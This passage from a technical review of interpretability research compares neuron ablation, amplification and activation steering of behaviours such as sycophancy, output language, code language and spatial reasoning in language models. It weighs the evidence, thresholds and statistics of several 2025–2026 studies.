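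| Ratio | Interpretation | Recommended intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | A small group of late neurons writes the behaviour | Ablate or amplify those neurons |
| Below 0.2 | The signal is already in the stream, and the neurons only react to it | Inject a direction, if the behaviour is linear |

Injection here means steering with *w* itself, by adding α*w* to the stream at the last token position, at one layer, each time the model generates a token. The rule includes no recommendation for ratios between 0.2 and 0.3.

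Liu and colleagues explain the two cases by how models learn. Pretraining on ordinary text leaves a model with certain tendencies, such as going along with what a user says, and later training on human feedback opposes some of them. If a few neurons produce this opposition, removing them lets the old tendency return. They call such a group of neurons an opposition circuit. The choice of language also comes from pretraining, but there is no reason for later training to oppose it. They call the circuit behind this choice a routing circuit and argue that it is spread across many attention heads.

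A comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after its later training gives this account some support. All the weight changes above the researchers' threshold were in the attention heads, and none were in the 50 neurons the method had picked out. The neurons seem to have existed already, and the later training changed which signals reached them.

### Eight behaviours in one model

The researchers applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

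| Behaviour | FFN/Skip ratio | Change in the gap after ablation | Success of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.57 | −64% | – |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | −80% | – |
| English or Chinese | 0.20 | 0% | 100% |
| Recall of facts | – | 0% | 0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | – | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | – | 0% | 0% |
| Tool use | – | 0% | – |
| Writing code | – | 0% | 0% |

Ablation affected only two of the eight behaviours. One was refusal, where it mostly changed the wording of the response rather than making the model comply. For the other six, the method still ranked some neurons highly, but removing them had no effect. Stronger interventions did little more. Amplifying the mathematics neurons changed nothing, and ablating 200 neurons for factual recall made the model lose at most one of 16 answers.

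The table is better evidence for the distinction between drivers and readouts than for the rule. Only three behaviours have a ratio, and two share the same value, so within this model the only evidence for the rule is a comparison of 0.57 with 0.20. The opposition explanation is also hard to test, because the researchers decide case by case whether later training opposed a tendency. For example, they list tool use as unopposed in the table but describe it in the text as a case of opposition through attention.

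A component that only reacts to a behaviour in one model may influence it in another. In SmolLM3-3B, ablating the neurons associated with writing code made the model write more code, so they had been suppressing the behaviour.

### Sycophancy: caving in and correcting

Liu and colleagues studied sycophancy most closely in Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 147,000 MLP neurons. In one test, the model answered a factual question correctly, then the user asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The model abandoned its correct answer on 11 of 30 questions. After the researchers ablated 20 neurons, it did so on none, although with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

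The other test put the false claim in the question, as in "The capital of France is London, right?" The 200 questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

| Intervention | Caved in to pushback | Corrected a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 52% |
| Ablation | 0% (20 neurons) | 0% (10 neurons) |
| Doubling 10 neurons | – | 88% |

Ablation therefore removed both a fault and a useful ability, while doubling strengthened the ability. Amplifying by a factor of five made the text less coherent, as expected from the limits that normalisation places on amplification.

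Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model question a claim. This leads the model to correct a user's false premise, but also to give up its own correct answer when that is the claim it questions. If this is right, doubling the neurons' activations should also make the model give up correct answers more often, but the amplification tests used only false premises.

A simpler explanation also fits: the neurons may only control whether a reply starts with "No" or "Yes", since the method chose them for that effect. With the neurons ablated, the model answered the pushback with "Yes, I am absolutely sure", which defends the correct answer. It answered the question about London with "Yes, that is correct", but then said that the capital of France is Paris, so the ablation had changed the opening and left the knowledge intact. Doubling the neurons' activations would make "No" more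 likely, and a model that said "No" to everything would score 100% on a test with only false premises. Adding true premises to the amplification test would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers also ablated the neurons one after another and counted how many of 16 false premises the model still corrected:

| Neurons ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
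| Corrections | 14 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Ablating the first neuron alone eliminated one correction and ablating the second alone eliminated two, but ablating both eliminated five. Liu and colleagues infer that the neurons cooperate, but contributions that simply add up could produce the same pattern, because a correction is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a prompt has a gap of 3 and each neuron contributes 2. Removing either one leaves a gap of 1, so the model still corrects the premise, but removing both leaves −1, so it doesn't.

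The repeat runs also can't have had quite the same baseline as the table. Each used a random half of the same 16 prompts. If the model corrects 14 of the 16, any eight must include at least six that it corrects, but the repeat runs started from an average of 5.6.

In Qwen3-4B the effects were smaller. Ablating 50 neurons reduced caving in from 60% to 16.7%, and doubling 10 raised corrections on the TruthfulQA questions from 49% to 63%. On the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, doubling raised corrections from 56% to 88%, so a test on those prompts alone would have overstated the benefit. Lowering the gap doesn't always change behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 200 sycophancy neurons lowered the gap by 30%, but the model still answered all 16 prompts correctly.

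### Language: no effect from ablation, a complete switch from injection

The results were reversed for the choice between English and Chinese. Ablating up to 200 of the highest-ranking neurons never made Qwen3-4B answer an English prompt in Chinese. Injecting the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 20 of 36 switched the language on 99.1% of 580 benchmark prompts. A switch counted only if the response had more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct. The same intervention at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 99.0%.

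At layer 18, the vector had no effect until its strength, α, reached about 30. Almost every response switched at strengths from 40 to 100, the highest value tested. Steering with the vector therefore had a much wider usable range than doubling the sycophancy neurons.

Liu and colleagues tried injection on 19 models, and it worked on three: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B. It failed on mathematics, step-by-step reasoning, code and factual recall. They conclude that these behaviours don't lie along a single direction, but two details of the tests weaken this conclusion.

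- They injected the directions for these four behaviours at strengths of up to 30. Language had only begun to respond at that strength, so a language test with the same limit would have looked like a failure too.
- For mathematics they also tried a difference-in-means vector, at 13 layers and four strengths. At best, 10% of 20 prompts showed the intended behaviour, the same as without steering. But the smallest multiplier was 10, where a multiplier of 1 adds the whole difference between the two averages. The vector's length grew from 0.33 at the first layer to 221 at the last, so in late layers even the weakest setting added a vector more than 2,000 long. The researchers report that most of the incoherent output came from settings like these.

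The mathematics result therefore shows that these vectors failed at these strengths, but a direction that works at a moderate strength could still exist. The results for the other three behaviours are even less certain, because the automatic check looked only at the first token and sometimes counted repetitive or ordinary text as a success.

### Whether the ratio supports the rule

Liu and colleagues report that the FFN/Skip ratio explains 81% of the variation in how much ablation lowers the gap across 13 models (R² = 0.81). This is the main evidence for the rule, but it covers only refusal, and sycophancy follows a different pattern. The R² of 0.81 also seems to belong to a different ratio from the one in the formula. They explain in their discussion that the predictive version counts everything the last layer contributes, including what its attention heads pass on from earlier neurons.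 The formula describes a version with only the MLP block, which had an R² of 0.52.

They acknowledge choosing the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 after seeing the results, so the same results can't confirm those thresholds. Individual models also depart from the line. Under the rule, ablation would not be recommended for Gemma-3-4B, which has a ratio of 0.20, yet ablating 50 neurons lowered its gap by 39%. Llama-3.2-3B's gap fell by the same 39%, although its ratio is three times as high, at 0.62.

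The advice on injection has a more basic problem. The general rule recommends it for ratios below 0.2. The analysis of the 19 models instead gives a ratio between 0.3 and 1.1 as a condition for success. No number meets both requirements, so the two statements must refer to different quantities. The published values point the same way:

| Model | Ratio in the main results | Ratio in the injection results | Outcome of injection |
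|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 (refusal and sycophancy), 0.20 (language) | 0.57 | Worked |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 6.10 | Incoherent |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.32 | 0.14 | Incoherent |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 0.43 | Incoherent |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.54 | Incoherent |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.20 | 0.20 | No effect |

The injection results for Qwen3-4B test language but use the model's ratio for refusal and sycophancy, 0.57. With the language ratio of 0.20, Qwen3-4B would fall outside the range for success, even though it was the most successful model. The general rule would recommend ablating neurons if the ratio were 0.57, but ablating them did nothing. The injection results don't use the refusal ratio for every model either, since the ratio they give for Qwen2.5-7B differs from its refusal ratio by a factor of six. Anyone applying the rule to a new model would have to guess which behaviour to calculate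 the ratio for.

The range from 0.3 to 1.1 is based on three successes, at 0.49, 0.57 and 1.03. Qwen3.5-2B failed even though it lies inside the range and has the bilingual training that is also required. With a lower limit of 0.45, any upper limit between 1.03 and 3.5 would have classified all 13 Qwen models correctly, so the data only loosely constrain the range. Every model the researchers class as bilingual is a Qwen model, and all the others are Llama or Gemma models, so the bilingual condition could reflect some other difference between Qwen and those families.

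The paper also contradicts itself about Llama. One appendix describes language as steerable "on Qwen and Llama", but the main text and the table of 19 models report that steering it failed on all five Llama models. The detailed table is more reliable.

Intervention strength may explain some of the failures, since the same α can be too weak in one model and strong enough to make another incoherent.

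### Language control in Llama and Gemma

Other researchers have changed the output language of models from both families in which injection failed. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, steered Gemma-2-9B with single sparse autoencoder features. For each language, they looked for features much more active on translated sentences than on the English originals, and raised one feature by its average difference in activation. On 500 English prompts, this produced Chinese in 97.8% of cases, Japanese in 93.8%, Spanish in 88.8% and French in 85.2%. These figures come from the best of three candidate features at the best layer, so they are somewhat optimistic.

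*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes language steering in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using vectors for 21 languages built in the feature space of sparse autoencoders. In Llama, the results depended on the choice of autoencoder. A widely used set gave almost no improvement at any layer because its features hardly separated the languages, but autoencoders trained for the paper on all 21 languages worked better.

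Neither study repeats the injection experiment. Chou and colleagues used an older Gemma model than Gemma-3-4B, which didn't respond to the injection, and both teams took their directions from the model's activations instead of its unembedding matrix. But the results make it unlikely that Llama and Gemma models lack a usable direction for language. A direction built from five common characters represents "Chinese" only crudely, and it may have been the wrong vector for those models.

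### Language neurons that do drive the output

The ablation result for language may also depend on the type of test. A neuron that promotes Chinese output is probably inactive on English text, so ablating it there would reveal nothing, as with component A on prompt Q in the first section. The natural test is to set the neurons to the values they take on Chinese text.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, did this for many languages. They looked for neurons that are active mainly in one language, then gave the model an unfinished factual sentence in another. They counted how often the intervention raised the probability of the answer in the neurons' language relative to the answer in the sentence's language. The table shows the averages for sentences in Indonesian.

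| Model | Neurons set to their typical value in the target language | Neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90% | 41% |
| Gemma2-2B | 88% | 42% |
| SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B | 90% | 41% |

Setting the neurons moved the answer in the intended direction on most prompts, so these neurons can drive the choice of language. Zeroing them had no consistent effect on average, although for some languages it clearly pushed the answer away from that language. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, zeroing the Chinese neurons favoured the Chinese answer on only 14% of prompts. The score counts only the direction of each change, not its size, so it doesn't show that the models went on to write in the new language. Despite the paper's title, the method is closer to steering by setting than to amplification, because it replaces each neuron's activation with a fixed value.

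Ablation can work too if the neurons are active and push the wrong way. Llama3-8B often answers in English when the user writes in another language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, zeroed 100 MLP neurons, most of them probably in the last layers, where the neurons that mattered for these switches were concentrated. They compared three ways of choosing the neurons and measured the share of lines in the correct language, averaged over 14 languages:

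| How they chose the 100 neurons | Lines in the correct language |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 35.7% |
| Most often among the important neurons | 35.8% |
| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Largest fall in importance after multilingual training | 77.8% |

A neuron's importance here is how much its output raises the probability of the word at which the model switches language. The last method compares the model with a version that received further training in many languages. The 100 neurons on the first list made no difference, but someone who had tried only that list would have wrongly concluded that late neurons have nothing to do with the choice of language.

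These results don't contradict the failed ablation in Qwen3-4B, which involved a different model and a different change of language. But they count against treating language in general as a routing circuit whose neurons only react. Ablating neurons can change a behaviour in one model, while in another the same behaviour may change only when researchers set neurons to new values.

### Readout or redundant

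A neuron that drives a behaviour can look like a readout if other neurons carry the same signal. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model predict the word "an". Their effects add up, and any five are enough, so removing one does almost no damage. Ablating them one at a time would therefore have labelled all six as readouts. Removing all six together changes the predictions about as much as removing nearly every MLP neuron in the same six layers. When only these six neurons and four that are always active were kept, out of 86,016, the model still made the same prediction on most of the prompts.

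*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives similar evidence from a network with a specially designed MLP block. One of its units distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit changed the next-token predictions negligibly, by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends ablating the feature's direction instead, which removes the signal from all the units that carry it.

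Ablating 50 or 200 neurons together, as Liu and colleagues did, deals with some of this redundancy. It doesn't deal with backups outside the list, and counterweights can make up for part of the loss as well. A more reliable diagnosis combines tests that fail for different reasons:

| Test | A true readout | A redundant driver | A driver that is inactive on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
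| Remove the signal's direction from the stream | Effect possible, because other components may use it | Effect | Little effect |
| Set it to its value from the opposite prompt | No effect | Effect possible, but other carriers may outweigh it | Effect |

The middle row gives more evidence about the signal than about the component. If removing the direction changes the behaviour, the network uses the signal, but a readout may carry a copy of it that no other part of the network depends on. To show that a component contributes to the behaviour, researchers still have to change that component, alone or together with others like it.

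A strong effect on an internal measurement cannot replace these tests. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports that patching three parts of a network shifted an internal readout of a language by almost equal amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63) but had very different effects on the answer (2.56, 0.44 and 0.35). Across individual trials, the two measurements had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.27. The size of the internal readout was a poor guide to how much the model used the signal, although the readout wasn't meaningless.

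### Middle layers or late layers

Injection switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese only when applied between about layer 9 and layer 22. At the very first layers, it turned the output into repeated characters, and from layer 24 onwards the model answered in normal English. In Billa's single-token tests, by contrast, steering worked only in late layers, both in Gemma-2-2B and in OLMo-2-1B. In OLMo-2-1B, steering towards "Paris" succeeded at layer 13 of 16 and failed at layer 8.

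The pattern in other studies depends on the task and method. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) covers steering the emotion of a response in three models that process text, sound and images.

| Study | What the researchers steered | Model | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | English to Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 9–22 of 36 | 25–61% |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Prompt's language to another | Llama-3.1-8B | 13–15 of 32 | 41–47% |
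| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Prompt's language to another | Gemma-2-9B | 14 and 23 of 42 | 33% and 55% |
| Chou and colleagues | English to four languages | Gemma-2-9B | 29–36 of 42 | 69–86% |
| *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* | Emotion | Three models | – | 48–74% |
| Billa | Single-token answers | Gemma-2-2B | 22–24 of 26 | 85–92% |

As with the steering of short-sightedness in the previous section, part of the difference comes from the task. Writing in Chinese means choosing a different character at each step, so the general signal has to arrive early enough for later layers to turn it into the right character. *Multilingual Steering by Design* found that steering Llama towards the prompt's own language worked better the later the layer, but switching to a different language worked best in the middle layers.

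This explains why late injection would produce poor Chinese, but not why it produced none. The vector *w* points from the English words to the Chinese characters in the unembedding, so it has the alignment with the output that Billa's linear accessibility measures. A strong enough injection at layer 30 should at least have made those few characters appear.

The most likely reason is steering strength. Liu and colleagues used α = 50 at every layer, but the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds its output. The same vector can therefore overwhelm the stream at layer 0 and barely change it at layer 30, which matches the pattern they observed. They tested different strengths only at layer 18, so that test can't show whether strength explains the difference between layers. Chou and colleagues scaled each push to the typical difference between languages at that layer, and their late interventions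 worked, which fits this explanation. But they also used another model and another kind of direction, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating the layer search in Qwen3-4B with α as a fixed fraction of the stream's length would show whether the late injections were too late or only too weak.

The emotion study gives further evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to the best layer for steering. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. The researchers also tried to predict the best steering layer with a two-parameter formula fitted separately to each model. The prediction was exact for one model, one layer off for another and nine layers off for the third.

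## Studies that tried several interventions on the same circuit

The studies in earlier sections differ in model, behaviour and prompts as well as in intervention, so comparing them reveals little about which intervention to choose. A few studies from 2026 applied several interventions to the same components.

### Why code models default to Python

Code models tend to write Python when a prompt doesn't name a language. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small group of components produces this tendency, and whether changing those components can make the model write Rust, C# or PHP instead.

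The main test used 64 pairs of short prompts. Each prompt contains a small function in one language and ends with a line such as "# language: python", so the next token has to start a new function. The score is the total probability of tokens that start a function in the target language, such as "fn" for Rust, minus the total for tokens that start one in Python, such as "def". It runs from −1 (all the probability is on Python) to 1 (all of it is on the target language).

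The procedure had four steps:

1. Mean-ablate each attention head and MLP block in turn on the target-language prompts, and keep the 12 or 40 whose ablation lowers the score most. This number is the component budget.
2. Patch the kept components' activations from a target-language run into the matching Python run. Then look for a smaller circuit by adding components one at a time until they reach 90% of the full set's effect.
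3. Compare the circuit with 30 random sets of the same size.
4. Steer by adding to each component the average difference between its activations on the two kinds of prompt, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8.

Kumar and colleagues ran this on ten models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, in 55 combinations of model, language, prompts and budget. They counted patching as a success if it made the score positive, and steering as a success if it made a target-language token the most likely.

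| | Base models, budget 12 | Base models, budget 40 | Instruction-tuned models, budget 12 | Base models, real programs, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit beats random sets | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Patching succeeds | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Steering succeeds | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

Excluding the real programs, patching succeeded in 2 of 45 cases and steering in 9, mostly because steering was applied more strongly. With a multiplier of 1, steering moves a component about as far as patching does, and it succeeded in only three cases, including the two where patching worked. The other six needed a multiplier of at least 2, and four of those needed at least 4, at which point the text often became repetitive.

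Steering succeeded in six of the nine cases with a circuit that beat random sets, but in only three of the other 36.

These tests also required more than changing a default. Every Python prompt in the main test had a Python example and a line asking for Python, so an intervention had to override an explicit instruction. On ten plain requests that named no language, the models' preference for Python was much weaker, and in three of 15 cases they leaned towards PHP instead. The models might be easier to redirect on those prompts, but Kumar and colleagues didn't report patching or steering results for them.

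### Null results from the budget, the prompts and the score

An earlier version of the study, which used only base models and a budget of 12, concluded that patching and steering never changed the language.

The larger budget changed that conclusion most clearly for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The circuit moved the score by −0.01 with a budget of 12 and by 1.25 with a budget of 40. The circuit found with the larger budget had only four components (the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24 and one attention head), so a budget of 12 had room for all of them. Most likely, at least one ranked below twelfth, which can easily happen when researchers ablate components one at a time and others compensate for the loss. For C# in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, by contrast, the successful circuit used 39 of the 40 candidates, so a budget of 12 may have been too small.

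However, the rise from one to six circuits overstates the improvement. Four of the six did better than random sets, but they moved the score by less than 0.07 from starting values between −0.69 and −0.93, so they had almost no practical effect.

A larger budget can also include harmful components. In five cases, patching made the model significantly more confident in Python. Each time, the search had failed to find a compact circuit and had kept every candidate. In CodeLlama-7B, most of the harm came from middle and late layers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a late activation suits only the context in which the network computed it, so moving it to another prompt creates a state the network doesn't normally reach. The model would then default to its most confident continuation, which is Python.

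The prompts alone can produce a null result. When the researchers replaced their short prompts with 128 pairs of real programs, the difference in score between target-language and Python prompts fell from about 1.6 to 0.01. The programs broke off at points where the next token was unlikely to be a keyword from either language, so both probabilities were close to zero. No intervention could have succeeded by this measure, whatever the components do. Comparing the scores for the two kinds of prompt before intervening would reveal the problem.

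The score may have hidden partial successes because it uses probabilities rather than logits. Suppose a model has only two options and gives Python a probability of 99%, which is a logit gap of about −4.6 and a score of −0.98. Raising the gap by 2 moves the score only to −0.86, while raising it by another 2 moves the score to −0.29. Two components that each raise the gap by 2 would therefore look nearly useless when tested separately.

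Steering has the opposite problem, since the score can rise without the model producing the target language. A multiplier of 8 moved CodeLlama-7B's Rust score from −0.69 to zero, but the most likely token still didn't belong to Rust. A score of zero can mean that the model has become unlikely to write either language, so Kumar and colleagues also checked the most likely token.

### Heads that are necessary but not sufficient

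In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) looked for the attention heads that three vision-language models use to judge whether one object is to the left of, above or in front of another. They paired each image with one in which the two objects had swapped places, and asked the same question about both. They then patched heads one at a time between the two runs and ranked them by how much of the original logit gap each restored.

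The researchers tested the ranking for necessity by mean-ablating the top heads until less than a tenth of the normal gap remained. They tested it for sufficiency by keeping only the top heads and mean-ablating the others. The table gives medians across datasets for the necessity test. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers steered that number of heads.

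| Model | Attention heads | Top heads ablated to remove 90% of the gap | The same in random order | Accuracy before steering | Steering top heads | Steering random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 91 | 69.4% | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 208 | 85.0% | +6.5 | −0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 | 96.5% | +1.4 | −0.1 |

No small set of heads passed the sufficiency test. The models recovered more than half of the gap only when the researchers kept 71–100% of the heads.

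Yet a single head in Gemma could restore the whole gap when patched into the run on the swapped image. The results are compatible because patching leaves every other head working, so the rest of the network can still identify the objects and process the question. The sufficiency test removes most of that processing, so it shows only that a few heads can't do the whole task alone. They may still control the answer, which is all that steering requires.

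The steering method amplifies a head's deviation from its own average along one direction:

h → h + α((h − μ)·v)v

Here *h* is the head's output, μ is its average, and *v* is the difference-in-means direction between opposite answers, such as "left" and "right", scaled to length one. With α = 2.75, the deviation along *v* becomes 3.75 times as large. If a head's output along *v* averages 10, and is 11 for "left" and 9 for "right", the new values are 13.75 and 6.25, so both move further from the average. Adding a fixed amount along *v* would instead favour "left" on every image, which could raise accuracy on a balanced test only by correcting an existing bias.

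Like amplification in general, this method needs a signal to start from. Gemma's accuracy on front-or-behind questions was about 50%, which is chance, and steering didn't improve it. The largest gains came where a model was already partly right. On one set of photographs, for example, Ministral's accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 67.4% to 87.6%. InternVL gained little on average, mostly because it already answered every question correctly in ten of the twelve test sets.

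Stöhr and colleagues also tried adding a fixed vector to the same heads, using a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. This slightly lowered the average score in all three models. They used a very low strength because higher ones usually reduced accuracy, and tuning the strength for individual datasets produced gains of only 2 to 3 points. The two methods steered the same heads but used different directions, so the better result from amplification could come from the direction, from amplifying rather than adding, or from both.

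### An emotion that passed the knockout test but could not be steered

Finding necessary components doesn't always provide a usable way to steer. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B classify the emotion of a scene as fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. For each of the three emotions, Zhou zeroed the MLP neurons that responded most selectively to it. Separately, Zhou steered the residual stream at layers 22 to 24 with a difference-in-means vector for each emotion. Zhou counted a steering strength as usable only if the model kept most of its overall accuracy and didn't give the same answer to more than 80% of the images.

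| Emotion | Neurons set to zero | Fall in correct answers for that emotion | Usable steering strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 256 | 12.9 points | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Happiness | 128 | 8.6 points | 0.5 |
| Sadness | 256 | 5.7 points | None |

All three emotions passed the knockout test, which required a fall of at least five points, little change in the other answers and a larger effect than matched controls. Sadness only just passed, since its fall of 5.7 points represents four of the 70 test images for that emotion, and three would have been too few.

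The sadness vector failed because it was too strong. At every positive strength tested, the model answered "sadness" for at least 98.6% of the images. The smallest of these strengths was 0.5, or half the average difference between sad and neutral scenes, so a lower strength may still work. The result shows that researchers can't use a knockout to determine the right steering strength.

The difference between neurons and directions is clearer in the fear results. Zhou applied both to another task, judging from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. The 65 test cases included 37 unsafe buildings, and the model normally identified only ten of them.

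| Intervention | Unsafe buildings identified, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Setting the fear neurons to zero | 11 |
| Doubling the fear neurons | 11 |
| Adding the fear direction | 28 |
| Subtracting the fear direction | 0 |

Steering also led the model to call ten of the other 28 buildings unsafe, compared with none before. It made the model more likely to report danger, but no better at detecting it. Almost all of the increase came from steering while the model described the photographs. When Zhou steered only the final judgement and left the description unchanged, the model identified one more unsafe building.

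The neurons that helped the model name fear were therefore the wrong ones for changing its judgement of buildings, possibly because they are barely active on photographs of buildings, so zeroing or doubling them would do little. Setting them to the values they take on frightening scenes would test this. Their location could also matter, since only 51 of the 256 neurons were in the layers that Zhou steered.

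### Suppressing an answer and installing another

Removing an answer is easier than replacing it with a particular one, according to evidence from Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). The paper uses attribution graphs, which show how much the features in a network influence one another and the answer. The features come from a transcoder, a separate network that approximates the MLP blocks with a large dictionary of directions.

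For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had 1,182 features. Birardi and Paulo tested how each one responded to several related prompts and sorted 458 of them into eight labelled groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". They then tried to swap answers by suppressing the groups for one entity and amplifying those for another. To change the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed features for Indiana and amplified features for Minnesota.

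They compared the labelled groups with random sets that had the same number of features in each layer, and with the most influential features in the graph. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the generated text.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
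| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Random features hardly ever installed the chosen answer, but in three of the four domains they suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Someone who measured only suppression would have ranked the random features higher in those domains.

Counting explains much of this asymmetry. Almost any damage can suppress the old answer, but installing a new one requires a signal for that specific answer. Suppose a disturbance scrambles the scores of the 50 state capitals so that each is equally likely to come out on top. The old answer then disappears 98% of the time, because any of the other 49 can replace it, while a particular new answer appears only 2% of the time.

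Some of the failed swaps with labelled groups also removed the old answer without producing the new one. When the researchers tried to replace the founder of Microsoft with the founder of Oculus, the model stopped giving the old answer but named the Oculus Rift instead of a person. In a swap from Kansas to New Hampshire, it wrote "Oklahoma City" rather than "Concord". The attention-scaling experiments in GPT-2 similarly removed far more copied answers than they added true ones.

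Installing an answer also depends more on the strength of the intervention than removing one does. Most successful swaps used amplification factors near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default of 20. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, a factor of 20 made the model begin with a fragment of computer code, while a factor of 5 produced the right answer. Birardi and Paulo tried factors of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses, and none succeeded. Amplification can also do more harm than removal. In one case, removing a set of neurons left text quality intact but amplifying the same set lowered it, for reasons the researchers leave open.

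The choice of features mattered as much as the strength. Features for the entity named in the prompt, such as the city, worked in only 4.8% of swaps when used alone. Features for the intermediate step, such as the state, worked in 28.5%, and features for the answer in 24.7%. Adding more features could lower the success rate. For books, the groups for the title and author together succeeded in 66.7% of swaps, but adding the group for the character named in the prompt reduced this to 5.6%. It therefore seems better to change features for the intermediate step or the answer than features for the entity named in the prompt.

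The success rates in the table are best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength when none of them worked, and counted the best result. With one fixed combination and the default strength, the highest rate for state capitals was 43.6%. They ran a similar search over strengths for the random sets, with three draws per pair, so the search can't explain why the random sets had much lower rates.

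### Choosing heads by causal effect or by probe

Researchers can choose which attention heads to steer by ranking them on how accurately a probe reads the behaviour from each one, or on what happens when they intervene on each one. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, using three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards verse instead of prose, criticism instead of praise, and refusal of harmless requests.

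They ranked the heads in several ways:

- **Patching:** Replace a head's output on the original prompt, such as a request for prose, with its output on the contrasting prompt, a request for verse. Then measure how much more likely the full verse response becomes relative to the prose one.
- **Knockout:** Make the same measurement on the original prompt after setting the head's output to zero.
- **Probe:** Train a classifier on each head's output and rank the heads by its accuracy.
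- **Random:** Choose heads at random.

They then steered the top-ranked heads with three methods. One added a difference-in-means vector, one set each head's output to a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts, and one learned an edit from examples. A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it the top score for each of showing the behaviour, staying relevant and being fluent. The table shows success rates averaged over all models, all behaviours, 12 settings for the number of heads steered and 10 steering strengths.

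| Steering method | Patching | Knockout | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference in means | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Setting to an average | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Learned edit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Overall | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Selection by patching did best overall, but its advantage over probes was large only when the researchers added a difference-in-means vector. Patching did better than probes in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and steering method, worse in six, and the same in three. When the researchers steered Qwen towards verse by setting heads to an average, the success rate was 0.45 with probes and 0.20 with patching.

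Knockout also measures a causal effect, but selecting heads by knockout did slightly worse overall than selecting them at random, so causal selection isn't always better. This is probably because the researchers knocked out heads on the original prompt, where the desired behaviour is absent. If a head writes a signal for verse only when the user asks for verse, knocking it out on a request for prose removes no such signal, as with component A on prompt Q. Knockout instead favours heads that keep the model to its original behaviour. Patching inserts the missing signal, which is much closer to what steering does. The test used to rank heads should therefore resemble the planned intervention.

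The averages measure how well each selection method works across many settings, not its best result. They include settings that steer every head, where the ranking makes no difference. With good settings, the choice of heads sometimes hardly mattered. For the criticism task, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, and on some models and tasks steering all heads worked as well as steering a selected few.

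The criticism task is also a doubtful measure of sycophancy, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe it as sycophancy reduction. The contrasting prompts came from users who said they loved or hated a haiku, and a response succeeded if it pointed out more flaws. A model could point out more flaws by deferring to an imaginary user who hates the poem. As with the sycophancy neurons in the previous section, the intervention may have changed the direction of the response without making the model more independent.

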